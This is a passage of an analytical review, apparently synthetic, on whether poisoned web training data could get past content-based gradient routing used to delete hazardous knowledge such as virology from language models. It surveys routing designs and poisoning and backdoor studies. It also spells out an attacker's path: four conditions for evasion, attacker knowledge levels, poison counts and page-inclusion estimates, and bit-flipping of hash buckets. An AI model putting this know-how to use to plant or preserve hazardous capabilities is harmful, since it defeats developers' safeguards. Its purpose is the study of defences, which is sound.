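# Can poisoned training data evade content-based routing of parameter updates?

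## What content-based routing is, and what it would mean to evade it

Content-based routing is a way of training a neural network in which the content of each training example determines which parts of the network that example may change. A language model developer could use it to steer hazardous material into one part of the model and delete that part before release. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, knowledge of which can help a researcher make a vaccine or help someone else design a pathogen. A developer may want to offer a model without that knowledge and avoid the cost of training a second one from scratch.

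If a routing rule depends on the content of the training text, whoever writes that text has some influence over the routing. Much of the training data for language models comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker might therefore write examples that the rule classifies as harmless but that still teach the model something hazardous. The updates from those examples would then go to the part of the model that the developer keeps.

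### From a text to an update

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) of a text from the ones before it, and a loss function scores its errors. The gradient of the loss lists how steeply the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The training program uses it to move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and a number called the learning rate sets the size of the step. After many steps, the parameters store the model's knowledge, usually spread so widely that nobody can identify which ones hold its knowledge of Spanish or virology.

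Routing alters the step by applying a mask, which is another list with one entry per parameter, usually 1 or 0. Multiplying the gradient by the mask, entry by entry, lets some updates through and cancels the others. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed masks that differ from one training example to the next as a general method for controlling which parts of a network learn what. The developer designates some parameters as removable and the rest as retained, and lets hazardous examples update only the removable ones. After training, the developer ablates the removable parameters, which means deleting them or setting them to zero.

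In the content-based version the mask follows from the text in three stages. An encoder, which is a separate network trained beforehand, assigns the text x an embedding e(x): a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meaning get lists that lie close together. The developer has divided the space of possible embeddings into buckets, either by grouping nearby embeddings into clusters or with a learned hash function, a network that turns an input into a short binary code. The embedding falls in some bucket b, and each bucket has its mask m_b. The full rule is

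x → e(x) → b → m_b

change in parameters = −η · (m_b ⊙ g(x))

where η is the learning rate, g(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, and ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The encoder, the bucket boundaries and the table of masks together make up the router.

Researchers have already built something similar at scale, though for another purpose. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) wanted small models that could fetch rare facts from a large store. They embedded 3.2 billion web documents with a publicly available encoder that outputs 384 numbers per text, split the embeddings into 16 clusters, and split each cluster again until they had four levels, with 65,536 clusters at the bottom. Each cluster has its own block of memory parameters, which only documents from that cluster update. A developer can delete a block, but the core of the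 model, called the anchor, learns from every document, so anything the anchor has also learned remains. A router meant for safety would have to keep the anchor from learning the material that developers may want to delete.

In a toy example, Spanish stands in for the hazardous knowledge and English for everything the developer wants to keep. The model has three parameters, of which the first two are retained and the third is removable. Each text's embedding is a pair of numbers. The benign bucket is centred on (1, 0) and the hazardous bucket on (0, 1), and each text goes to the bucket whose centre is nearer. The learning rate is 0.1.

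| Document | Embedding | Bucket | Mask | Gradient | Change in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English story about a lost dog | (0.9, 0.1) | benign | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) | (−0.04, +0.02, 0) |
| Spanish story about a lost dog | (0.1, 0.9) | hazardous | (0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.3, −0.6) | (0, 0, +0.06) |
| English story whose characters speak Spanish | (0.7, 0.4) | benign | (1, 1, 0) | (0.2, 0.6, −0.4) | (−0.02, −0.06, 0) |

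Ablation sets the third parameter to zero, which removes everything the model learned from the Spanish story. The story with Spanish dialogue is mostly English, so its embedding lies nearer the benign centre, and the router sends its whole gradient to the retained parameters. Whatever part of that −0.06 came from the dialogue therefore remains after ablation. Because each document gets a single mask, the router could have kept the dialogue out of the retained parameters only by sending the whole story to the hazardous bucket, and then those parameters would have learned nothing from the English in it.

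Nobody designed that third story to fool the router, but an attacker would try to write documents like it, with an embedding as close to (1, 0) as possible and a gradient that carries as much Spanish as possible.

### Four conditions that must hold together

Misrouting means sending a hazardous example to a benign bucket, whether by accident or deliberately. Evasion is deliberate misrouting that leaves the hazardous capability in the model after ablation. To achieve it, an attacker needs the same set of documents to meet four conditions.

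1. Entry. The attacker gets the documents into the training data, in sufficient number.
2. Placement. Their embeddings fall in benign buckets.
3. Teaching. Training on them still teaches the hazardous thing.
4. Survival. The lesson sits in the retained parameters, and the model still has it once the developer has deleted the others.

Failure at any one of them defeats the attack. Nor are they independent. The obvious way to move a text into a benign bucket is to take out the words and topics that make it hazardous, and each such edit may take some of the lesson with it. Placement is easy for a recipe for soup, which teaches nothing dangerous, and teaching is easy for a hazardous manual, which any decent encoder will recognise. The claim that poison can evade content-based routing depends on there being enough texts in between. Survival is uncertain even then, because of absorption, the tendency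 of unlabelled hazardous examples to update the removable parameters anyway once these have specialised. (In the toy case the benign mask rules this out by blocking the third parameter. Some real designs leave it open for exactly this reason.)

The evidence for each condition comes from a different line of research. This section ends with the first condition, entry, and the following sections cover the others in order.

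### Problems that resemble evasion

The closest case to deliberate evasion is accidental mislabelling. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Those stories resemble the labelled ones, which gives absorption a chance to work. An attacker, however, would choose which documents the labelling misses and could put every poisoned document in the same blind spot, so good results under random label errors are weak evidence about an attack. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) study errors closer to this kind, using a monitor that never flags certain sorts of misbehaviour, however often they occur.

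A backdoor is a behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input, so that the model seems normal the rest of the time. Evasion needs no trigger, because the attacker wants the capability to remain available to anyone who asks. An attacker could also plant a backdoor in a routed model without evasion, using text about infrastructure or cars that the router would correctly classify as benign. Ablating the hazardous parameters would then be irrelevant to the backdoor.

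Some poisoning only makes a model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a fraction ε of its training tokens is corrupt. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The relative increase followed a power law, roughly C·ε^a, with an exponent a that varied with model size and training time. The paper used larger fractions of poison than studies of backdoors do, because it studied general damage. An attacker trying to evade routing instead wants a model good enough for the developer to release.

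Another attack is relearning, in which someone who has the released model trains it further on the material that the developer removed. Shilov and colleagues found that a model from which they had removed biology needed 92 million tokens of biology text to reach the level of one that had never lost the subject, compared with 13 million for a model that had gone through a conventional unlearning procedure after training. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, limit their adversary to about half a million tokens, and note that with much more data even a model that never saw the topic would partly recover it. Relearning requires access to the weights, as well as data and computing power after release, whereas evasion requires only influence over the training data beforehand. Evasion might still make relearning easier if it leaves some knowledge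 of the removed material in the retained parameters.

### What the attacker knows about the router

How hard placement is depends on what the attacker knows of the encoder and the bucket boundaries. Three grades cover most cases.

An attacker with no knowledge of the router may suspect that it exists but cannot test a draft against it. The only strategy is to write text that any reasonable encoder would place among benign texts. Recent work on poisoning web data mostly assumes roughly this kind of outsider. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who does not know which pages the developer will collect and has no access to the training code or the model, but can practice on publicly released filtering tools.

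With a similar encoder, the attacker can compute embeddings that approximate the developer's. Texts that land in a benign region under one encoder may also do so under the other, but how often this happens has to be measured. This grade is easy to reach because developers have reasons to use public encoders, and the one Pouransari and colleagues chose is free to download. An attacker who guesses the encoder correctly but has never seen the cluster centres falls somewhere between this grade and the next. That attacker doesn't know the exact boundaries of a benign region, which matters less if the poisoned text can sit in the middle of the region than if it must stay near the edge.

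An attacker with full knowledge has the same encoder and bucket boundaries as the developer's router. They can compute the bucket of every draft before publishing it and discard the drafts that fail to evade the router. This is the usual setting for an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the poison against it. An employee could have this knowledge, and so could anyone if the developer published the router. A defence that withstands this attacker does not depend on secrecy.

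### How much poison an attacker needs

Getting poisoned data into the training corpus at first seems the step most likely to fail, because the corpus holds billions of documents and an attacker's share would be tiny. Researchers used to express the amount of poison needed as a percentage of the data, commonly 0.1%, which for a large model is far more text than an outsider could plausibly plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data.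 They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. The attack aimed to create a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured its success by the rise in perplexity after the phrase.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor in any of the models, but 250 were enough for all of them. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly damaged text. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it.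 One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

Smaller experiments in the same study had similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. In another, they fine-tuned a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Continued training on clean text did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

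These behaviours require a model to learn very little from the poison. Gibberish requires no knowledge, a model that switches to German within a few hundred training steps must already have been able to produce German, and a chat model that complies with a harmful request draws on its earlier training. In each case the poison linked a trigger to something the model could already do. To evade a router, however, an attacker has to supply the ability itself, because routing is meant to keep that ability out of the retained parameters. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the amount of data needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour, and Anthropic, in its summary of the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours.

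*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more complex backdoors do require more poisoned documents. It tested whether poisoning could make a model that operates a computer through typed commands run a command of the attacker's choosing when a trigger appears. The backdoor had to survive all the later stages of training, which used clean data. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the figure for the less effective trigger was 1.4% in a single training run, even though this was ten times the number of documents that sufficed for a gibberish backdoor. At the higher rate, the attack worked more often on larger models. With the better trigger, its success rose from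 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion, although every model was trained on the same amount of text.

Implanted facts resemble hazardous knowledge more closely than triggers do, and they also take a lot of data to teach. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models trained further on synthetic documents containing a false fact typically began to treat it as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and implausible facts needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 40 false facts and an 8-billion-parameter model. The belief rate rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500. Neither result transfers directly to hazardous knowledge. A false fact conflicts with what the model learned elsewhere, whereas hazardous knowledge is true and fits with the surrounding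 science, which may make it easier to teach, but a useful hazardous capability usually requires more than one fact.

Getting the documents into the corpus is a separate difficulty. Anthropic considers it the greater one, because attackers were already limited more by access to data that a developer would collect than by the number of examples they could insert. Graf and colleagues used simulations on archived web pages to estimate how often text added by outsiders, such as public comments, would reach the corpus. Of the pages they scanned, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction preserved the added text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for form, language and quality. Together, these rates give an inclusion probability of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give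 a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider it within reach of automated posting. By contrast, they found that text in automated web advertisements almost never reaches the corpus.

A router increases the number of pages the attacker needs. If only a fraction q of the poisoned documents lands in benign buckets, the attacker needs n/(p·q) pages, so a router that catches nine in ten multiplies the number by ten. Routing may also remove an obstacle for the attacker, because a developer who relies on it can leave hazardous text in the training data instead of filtering it out beforehand. Poison that a hazard filter would have discarded then reaches the router.

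Graf and colleagues also tested whether such text would change a model once included in its training data. When 0.1% of training tokens were poisoned to favour one company over a rival, base models with up to 1.3 billion parameters shifted towards the favoured company by about 19 to 21 percentage points. Ordinary instruction tuning, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, then cut the shift to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Less of the shift therefore remained in the largest model than in the smallest, the reverse of the trend with size in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Graf and colleagues studied a general preference, while Hu and colleagues studied a response to a specific trigger, and the model sizes also differed. Nobody has yet shown which trend an implanted capability would follow.

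None of these experiments involved a routed model. They make it plausible that a patient outsider with automated tools could get poisoned documents into the training data, at least where a few hundred are enough. Teaching a model a body of knowledge would probably take thousands of documents or more, and the encoder would have to misroute each one.

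## Designs that route updates, and the signal each one uses

Most published routing designs compute their masks from something other than an embedding, such as a label that a person or classifier has attached to the text, or a record of where the text came from. An attacker can rewrite a text at will but may have less influence over its label or recorded source, so the choice of signal affects how hard placement is. The training rule also matters, because in several designs hazardous text that the router has identified correctly still updates some retained parameters, and hazardous text that it has missed can still update the removable ones.

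### Routing by label

Cloud and colleagues put the mask inside backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards from the loss through the network. Each node v passes its output on to one or more later nodes u. Ordinary backpropagation finds the effect of v on the loss L by adding up its effects through each u. Gradient routing multiplies every term in that sum by a weight α, which the developer sets according to the training example:

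∂L/∂v = Σ_u α_(v,u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

When every α is 1, training proceeds as usual, and an α of 0 stops the learning signal at that connection. The α values affect only learning, so the model still uses all its parameters to predict the next token.

Their 2024 method for removing a capability has three steps, which they call expand, route, ablate.

1. Expand. The developer adds new neurons, with random starting values, to certain layers. These are the removable parameters.
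2. Route. The whole network trains from scratch. On selected tokens in hazardous texts, the developer lowers the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, to zero or even below it, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Ablate. The developer deletes the new neurons and trains the model briefly on benign text to repair the damage.

The first test used a model of 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. Stories that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland counted as hazardous, and they made up a fifth of the data. When all of these stories were labelled, routing did no better than existing methods. A model trained from scratch on filtered data was the hardest to retrain on the removed stories, and routing matched a conventional unlearning method only after Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage it did. Routing had an advantage when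 some labels were missing.

A second test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, used an even simpler signal, a list of 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". The router confined learning from those tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these neurons alone harmed performance on general web text about as much as on virology text. After a short repair and retraining on two virology documents, the loss on virology text was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement barely changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict the listed words. A word list is still a weak router against an attacker, who can avoid the words on it.

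Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), by Shilov and colleagues, computes the full gradient first and only then applies the mask, as in the toy example with Spanish stories. By contrast, blocking the signal inside backpropagation changes the gradients of everything earlier in the network, which disturbs training, and it still lets hazardous text update the weights that carry the masked neurons' output onwards. In every layer, SGTM's removable parameters are those of one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 feed-forward neurons, which process each token separately.

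SGTM divides the training data into three streams.

| Stream | Parameters used for prediction | Parameters that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous: the classifier is confident that the text is hazardous | all | removable only |
| Unlabelled: the classifier is unsure | all | removable and retained |
| Benign: the classifier is confident that the text is harmless | retained only | retained only |

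The benign stream accustoms the model to working without its removable parameters. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested a model without this preparation. They confined the updates from repeated stories to one set of neurons and the updates from all other stories to another, but every neuron took part in every prediction. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one. Deleting the first set of neurons also damaged its performance on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on, even though the repeated stories had never updated the remaining neurons.

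A mask controls which parameters change, but the size and direction of each change depend on the whole network. Suppose the right output for a benign text is 1, and the model's output is the sum of a retained part r and a removable part m. If m already contributes 0.3 because of something it learned from hazardous text, training on the benign text will bring r to 0.7. Removing m then leaves an output of 0.7. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation and proved a version of it for a two-layer linear network. After N further training steps at learning rate γ, the outputs of the ablated model and a model that never saw the isolated example differ by at least N·γ·(1 − γ)^N·c²·‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and c is the smallest similarity between any two training inputs. The bound grows until N reaches about 1/γ.

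Poisoned text that looks plainly harmless would serve an attacker better than text that looks doubtful, because it would go to the benign stream, where the removable parameters are switched off and absorption cannot happen. Poison in the unlabelled stream can update the removable parameters, so absorption may reduce what the retained ones learn from it. The published experiments give little idea of how large this difference is, because Shilov and colleagues filled the benign stream at random, with a quarter of the English stories in one experiment and a tenth of the non-biology articles in another. They put all other benign text in the unlabelled stream, along with the Spanish stories whose labels they had withheld.

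In their more realistic experiment, they removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens. They converted each loss into the computing power an ordinary model would have needed to reach it. After ablation, the model predicted biology text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computing power. The figure was 5% for a model trained without the biology articles, and 4% for one trained without the medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well.

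SGTM did more harm to neighbouring subjects than the narrow filter, but less than the broad one. The harm was equivalent to losing 38% of the computing power with SGTM, 7% with the narrow filter and 67% with the broad filter. On general knowledge, SGTM's loss was equivalent to about 5%, whereas both filters produced a small gain because the freed training time went to other articles. SGTM was also far more efficient than the original form of gradient routing, which ended roughly where the narrow filter had been after a fifth of its training.

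Strict masking also has a drawback for developers who want to offer the full model to trusted users. Even before ablation, the model had learned biology only as well as an ordinary model with 15% of the training. Letting biology text update some of the other weights improved this considerably, and ablation still removed the knowledge effectively. This gives developers a commercial reason to loosen the masks, but looser masks let more hazardous text update the parameters they keep after ablation.

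GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, makes this trade-off adjustable. Roland and colleagues give every feed-forward layer a large core and one small module for each hazardous subject. The layer's output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ_i m_i · E_i(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E_i is module i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Each training batch contains either general text or text on one hazardous subject, and three settings control what happens to the batch.

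- Core batches contain general text. The core always predicts and learns. With probability p_cr, one module chosen at random joins in and learns too.
- Auxiliary batches contain text on subject i. The core and module i both predict. Module i always learns, but the core learns only with probability p_as.
- The factor p_af sets how often training draws on each hazardous dataset.

After training, the developer can delete any combination of modules, so four modules give sixteen possible models.

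The setting p_as matters most for evasion. In the main experiment it was 0.5, so about half of the correctly labelled virology batches also updated the core. Roland and colleagues varied it in a small model trained on stories, with certain story topics as the knowledge to remove. They report a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but also raised it on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, so the model kept much more of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. Anything the core learns from poisoned data adds to what this setting already allows it to learn.

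The other probability, p_cr, guards against co-adaptation and also works best at moderate values. When p_cr was 0, the core did well alone (0.98) but worse with a module switched on (0.87). When it was 1, the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio fell to 0.79 without them.

With complete labels, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering. The story experiment used 26 million parameters and four removable topics out of 48. The ratio on removed topics was 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for separately filtered models, and on general stories it was 0.94 and 0.96 respectively. A larger experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. One GRAM run approximated five filtered models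 with a fifth of their combined training compute.

The resemblance to filtering held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects. But Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each size from 2 billion parameters upwards, and the largest gave an anomalous result on the subject it was meant to keep. With complete labels, GRAM had little advantage over the simpler method of training a model on filtered text and then adding a small set of extra weights for each hazardous subject.

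All these designs need a source of labels. Shilov and colleagues knew which stories were in Spanish because they had ordered the translations. They labelled each Wikipedia article with the highest-scoring of 64 topics in the site's own classification service. Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets at once. For example, they counted a paper as cybersecurity if it came from certain subject categories of a preprint server, so the label reflected the paper's origin more than its content.

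Few web pages come with such a category, so a developer who wanted to apply GRAM or SGTM to the open web would probably need a classifier to label pages from their text. Choosing masks from those labels would have the same weakness as choosing buckets from text embeddings, because the attacker writes the text that both methods use as input.

A classifier may still be harder to mislead than a general-purpose encoder, because its makers can train it on the distinction that matters, while the encoder groups texts by overall similarity. Even so, the available classifiers are imprecise on ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues cite one for hazardous biology that catches 98% of hazardous texts, but only 44% of the texts it flags are hazardous. In their summary of GRAM, Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question and add that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production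 models.

### Routing by content

*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, describes Clustered Gradient Routing, which uses no labels.

1. Group the training texts into clusters by meaning.
2. Divide the model's parameters into blocks that do not overlap.
3. Train a small router that takes a text's cluster as its input and decides which block should receive the main part of the update.
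4. Use all blocks for every prediction, but mask the gradients so that each cluster mostly updates its own block.
5. To remove a text later, freeze the router, find the text's block and apply an existing unlearning method to that block alone.

In the notation of the full routing rule, training determines the mask m_b for each bucket b, whereas the developer sets it in the other designs. The text's content still determines its bucket. An attacker who can choose a poisoned document's cluster therefore also chooses its block, but must know the trained router to predict which block that will be.

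The method does not delete the block, so its benefit on clean data is modest. On two standard unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, adding clustering to existing methods left the models more useful after unlearning. They forgot the target texts about as well as with the existing methods alone, and the remaining privacy risk was comparable. For a developer worried about hazardous knowledge, complete forgetting matters more than preserved usefulness. Co-adaptation may also be a problem here, since all blocks take part in every prediction.

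An older design, c-BTM (cluster, branch, train, merge), separates the clusters much more strictly by giving each one its own language model. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* to make training cheaper. The models never exchange updates, so they can train on separate groups of processors.

The procedure first removes very common words and replaces all numbers with a placeholder. It then embeds each document using word counts, giving more weight to words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. A standard compression step reduces each embedding to 100 numbers. An algorithm then finds between 2 and 128 cluster centres, keeping the clusters equal in size. It needs only a sample of the corpus, about 384,000 documents for web text, and every other document joins the cluster with the nearest centre.

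Next, the developer makes one copy of an existing language model for each cluster and trains it on that cluster's documents only. When someone uses the finished system, it embeds the text so far and combines the predictions of these expert models. The weight of expert j is proportional to

exp(−d_j² / T)

where d_j is the distance from the embedded text to the centre of cluster j, and T is a constant that controls how strongly the nearest experts dominate. The system can ignore all but the two or four nearest experts with little loss of quality.

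On clean data, the experts together predicted text better than a single model trained with the same amount of compute. A combination of 1.3-billion-parameter experts, with 5.2 billion parameters in use at a time, matched a single 6.7-billion-parameter model and took 29% as much compute to train. Clusters worked as well as human-made categories and much better than random groups. This is good evidence that the algorithm's clusters reflect real differences in subject matter, at least for ordinary documents.

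As a safety measure, c-BTM would have an obvious strength, since a misrouted document can change only one expert. If that expert's cluster is benign, it survives when the hazardous experts are deleted, but it may never be used for a question on the hazardous subject. The weights depend on the question's embedding, so the poisoned expert contributes only if its cluster centre is among the nearest that remain. An attacker would have to place the hazardous material in a cluster that looks benign during training but is close enough to later questions. Even without an attacker, deleting an expert does not remove anything the general model had already learned, because every expert starts as a copy of that model.

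The choice of embedding also matters. Gururangan and colleagues point out that word counts define a domain by its vocabulary, which may not match other ideas of what a text is about. Someone could probably move a text across such a boundary by writing about a hazardous subject in another field's vocabulary. The neural encoder that Pouransari and colleagues used for their hierarchical memories should depend less on individual words.

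### Routing by source

A router can use only an identifier for each text, ignoring the text's meaning and any label. Ghosal and colleagues did this in Memorization Sinks to solve a different problem. Language models memorise passages that occur many times in their training data, which can expose private or copyrighted text. In each feed-forward layer, 70% of the neurons are shared and take part in every prediction, and the remaining 30% are sinks. Each passage's identifier switches on the same selection of sinks every time the passage appears. Sinks that are switched off don't contribute to the prediction and aren't updated. After training, the developer removes all the sinks.

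Under this rule, a passage can still update the shared neurons, so the method relies on interference from other texts to limit how much of it they memorise. Between two appearances of the passage, the shared neurons are updated on many other texts and partly lose its exact wording. The passage's own sinks are updated on far fewer other texts, so they retain more of it. Once the sinks predict the passage well, the remaining error is small, and training does little more to make the shared neurons memorise it. Many different texts reinforce the patterns they have in common, so those patterns stay in the shared neurons.

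Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of web text with some repeated children's stories. An ordinary model predicted the repeated stories far better than new ones. Removing the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the model still predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. The method still worked when the identifiers were inconsistent in up to about one repetition in ten.

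This design suits memorised passages better than hazardous subjects. Thousands of virology texts share a lot of content, which the shared neurons would retain. Shilov and colleagues' results support this interpretation. They used a variant of SGTM that closely resembles Memorization Sinks to remove biology from their Wikipedia model. It preserved general knowledge better than strict masking, but its trade-off between keeping and removing knowledge was worse than that of strict masking or either filter. Ghosal and colleagues' objection to strict masking is therefore compatible with Shilov and colleagues' preference for it, because the first group wanted to remove individual passages and the second an entire subject.

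The same researchers later extended the idea from passages to sources in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). A source can be a single document, a publisher or a group of related documents. In these models, called NULLs, the source's identifier seeds a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same random-looking output from the same seed, and that output determines which sinks are active. Two articles on closely related topics but from different sources therefore get unrelated selections of sinks, whereas clustering or a learned hash function would tend to put them in the same bucket.

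Their main experiment treated each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles as a source, with its title as the identifier. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on seven passes through the encyclopedia, about 32 billion tokens in total. Each feed-forward layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, 100 of which were active for each article. On average, two articles therefore share about one sink per layer, and each sink is active for about 75,000 articles. To remove an article, the developer stops using its set of sinks or permanently sets those neurons to zero.

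Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect with fill-in-the-blank questions, counting a fact as known if the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the average for several plausible wrong ones. Switching off an article's sinks removed most facts that appeared only in that article and left facts that also appeared elsewhere almost unchanged. The model could still answer some questions about the removed article, but so could a model retrained without it, apparently by inferring the answers from related material. Two conventional unlearning methods damaged shared facts about as quickly as they removed the targeted ones. The model with sinks averaged 0.560 on four general benchmarks, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model of the same size.

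In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues used content as the signal. They sorted web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, added the seven Harry Potter books as one more cluster, and treated each cluster as a source. With the books' sinks off, the model did no better on the text of the books, or on questions about them, than a model that had never trained on them. The experiment shows that sinks can isolate a large body of related text, not just a single article. It does not test whether the router can recognise such text, because the researchers assigned the books to their cluster themselves.

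The system also uses embeddings when someone queries the model, because a question has no source identifier. It embeds the question, compares it with an embedding of each source's training text, and switches on the sinks of the most similar source. If the developer has disabled that source, the system uses the next most similar one. This reverses the attacker's task for knowledge held in the sinks. A poisoned article gets its own sinks whatever its topic, and it is most useful to the attacker if it closely resembles the questions people will later ask. Its sinks remain available unless the developer finds out that its source is hazardous too.

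NULLs let every source update the shared neurons. Roland and colleagues mention this as a possibly important difference from GRAM, which restricts how often hazardous text can update the core. Anything a model learns from many sources would probably be stored in the shared neurons, where switching off any one source does not remove it. How well source routing resists poisoning therefore depends partly on how many separate sources an attacker can create.

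The table below lists the signal each design used in its experiments and the scale of its largest test. The attacks in the last column all take place after training, so none of them poisons the training data.

| Design | Signal | Who controls the signal | Largest test | Adversary tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Keywords or single tokens | The developer picks the list, the writer picks the words | 0.7 billion parameters | Retraining on a few removed examples |
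| SGTM | Known language, or topic from a classifier | The developer picks the classifier, the writer supplies its input | 254 million parameters | Fine-tuning on the removed subject |
| GRAM | Dataset of origin | The developer, who assigns a label to each dataset | 5 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on the removed subject |
| Clustered Gradient Routing | Cluster of similar texts | The writer, through the text, within clusters the developer has set up | TOFU and MUSE benchmarks | Privacy risk after unlearning |
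| c-BTM | Nearest cluster by word counts | The writer, through the choice of words | 6.7 billion parameters per expert | None |
| Memorization Sinks | Identifier of a repeated passage | The developer, who matches up the repetitions | 1.7 billion parameters | None |
| NULLs | Article title, or cluster of similar texts | The developer defines the sources, the publisher or writer determines which one a text belongs to | 1 billion parameters | Adversarial prompts and fine-tuning |

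## Placing an example in a chosen bucket: evidence from learned hash functions

Placement, the second condition, has a counterpart in image search. Many image search systems use learned hash functions, and researchers have spent several years finding ways to give a picture the same hash code as an unrelated one. A router built on a hash function would assign buckets in the same way, so these attacks give some idea of how well it would keep poisoned examples out of the wrong buckets.

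### From an embedding to a binary code

A learned hash function has two parts. A neural network f turns an input x into K numbers, and a threshold then reduces each number to its sign:

F(x) = sign(f(x))

The result is a code of K bits, each +1 or −1. Inputs with the same code share a bucket, so 8 bits allow 256 buckets. 16 bits allow 65,536, which is the number of clusters at the lowest level of the memory model that Pouransari and colleagues built. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ. For example, if f(x) is (0.8, −0.3, 0.02, −1.5), the code is (+, −, +, −), which is at Hamming distance 1 from (+, −, −, −).

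The threshold keeps only each number's sign, so 0.02 and 5 give the same bit, while 0.02 and −0.02 give opposite bits. If any of an input's numbers is close to zero, a very small change can therefore move the input into a different bucket.

Longer codes have more such weak points. Suppose each number independently has a 5% chance of being close enough to zero for an attacker to flip its sign. With 8 bits, 34% of inputs have at least one such number, and with 96 bits, 99% do. Flipping one bit is enough to move an input out of its bucket, but to move it into a particular bucket the attacker has to get every bit right, which becomes harder as the code gets longer.

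### How close two embeddings must lie

The simplest hash of an embedding uses random hyperplanes. A hyperplane is a flat surface that divides a space in two, as a line divides a sheet of paper. The developer draws K random hyperplanes through the origin of the embedding space, and each bit of the hash records which side of one hyperplane the embedding is on.

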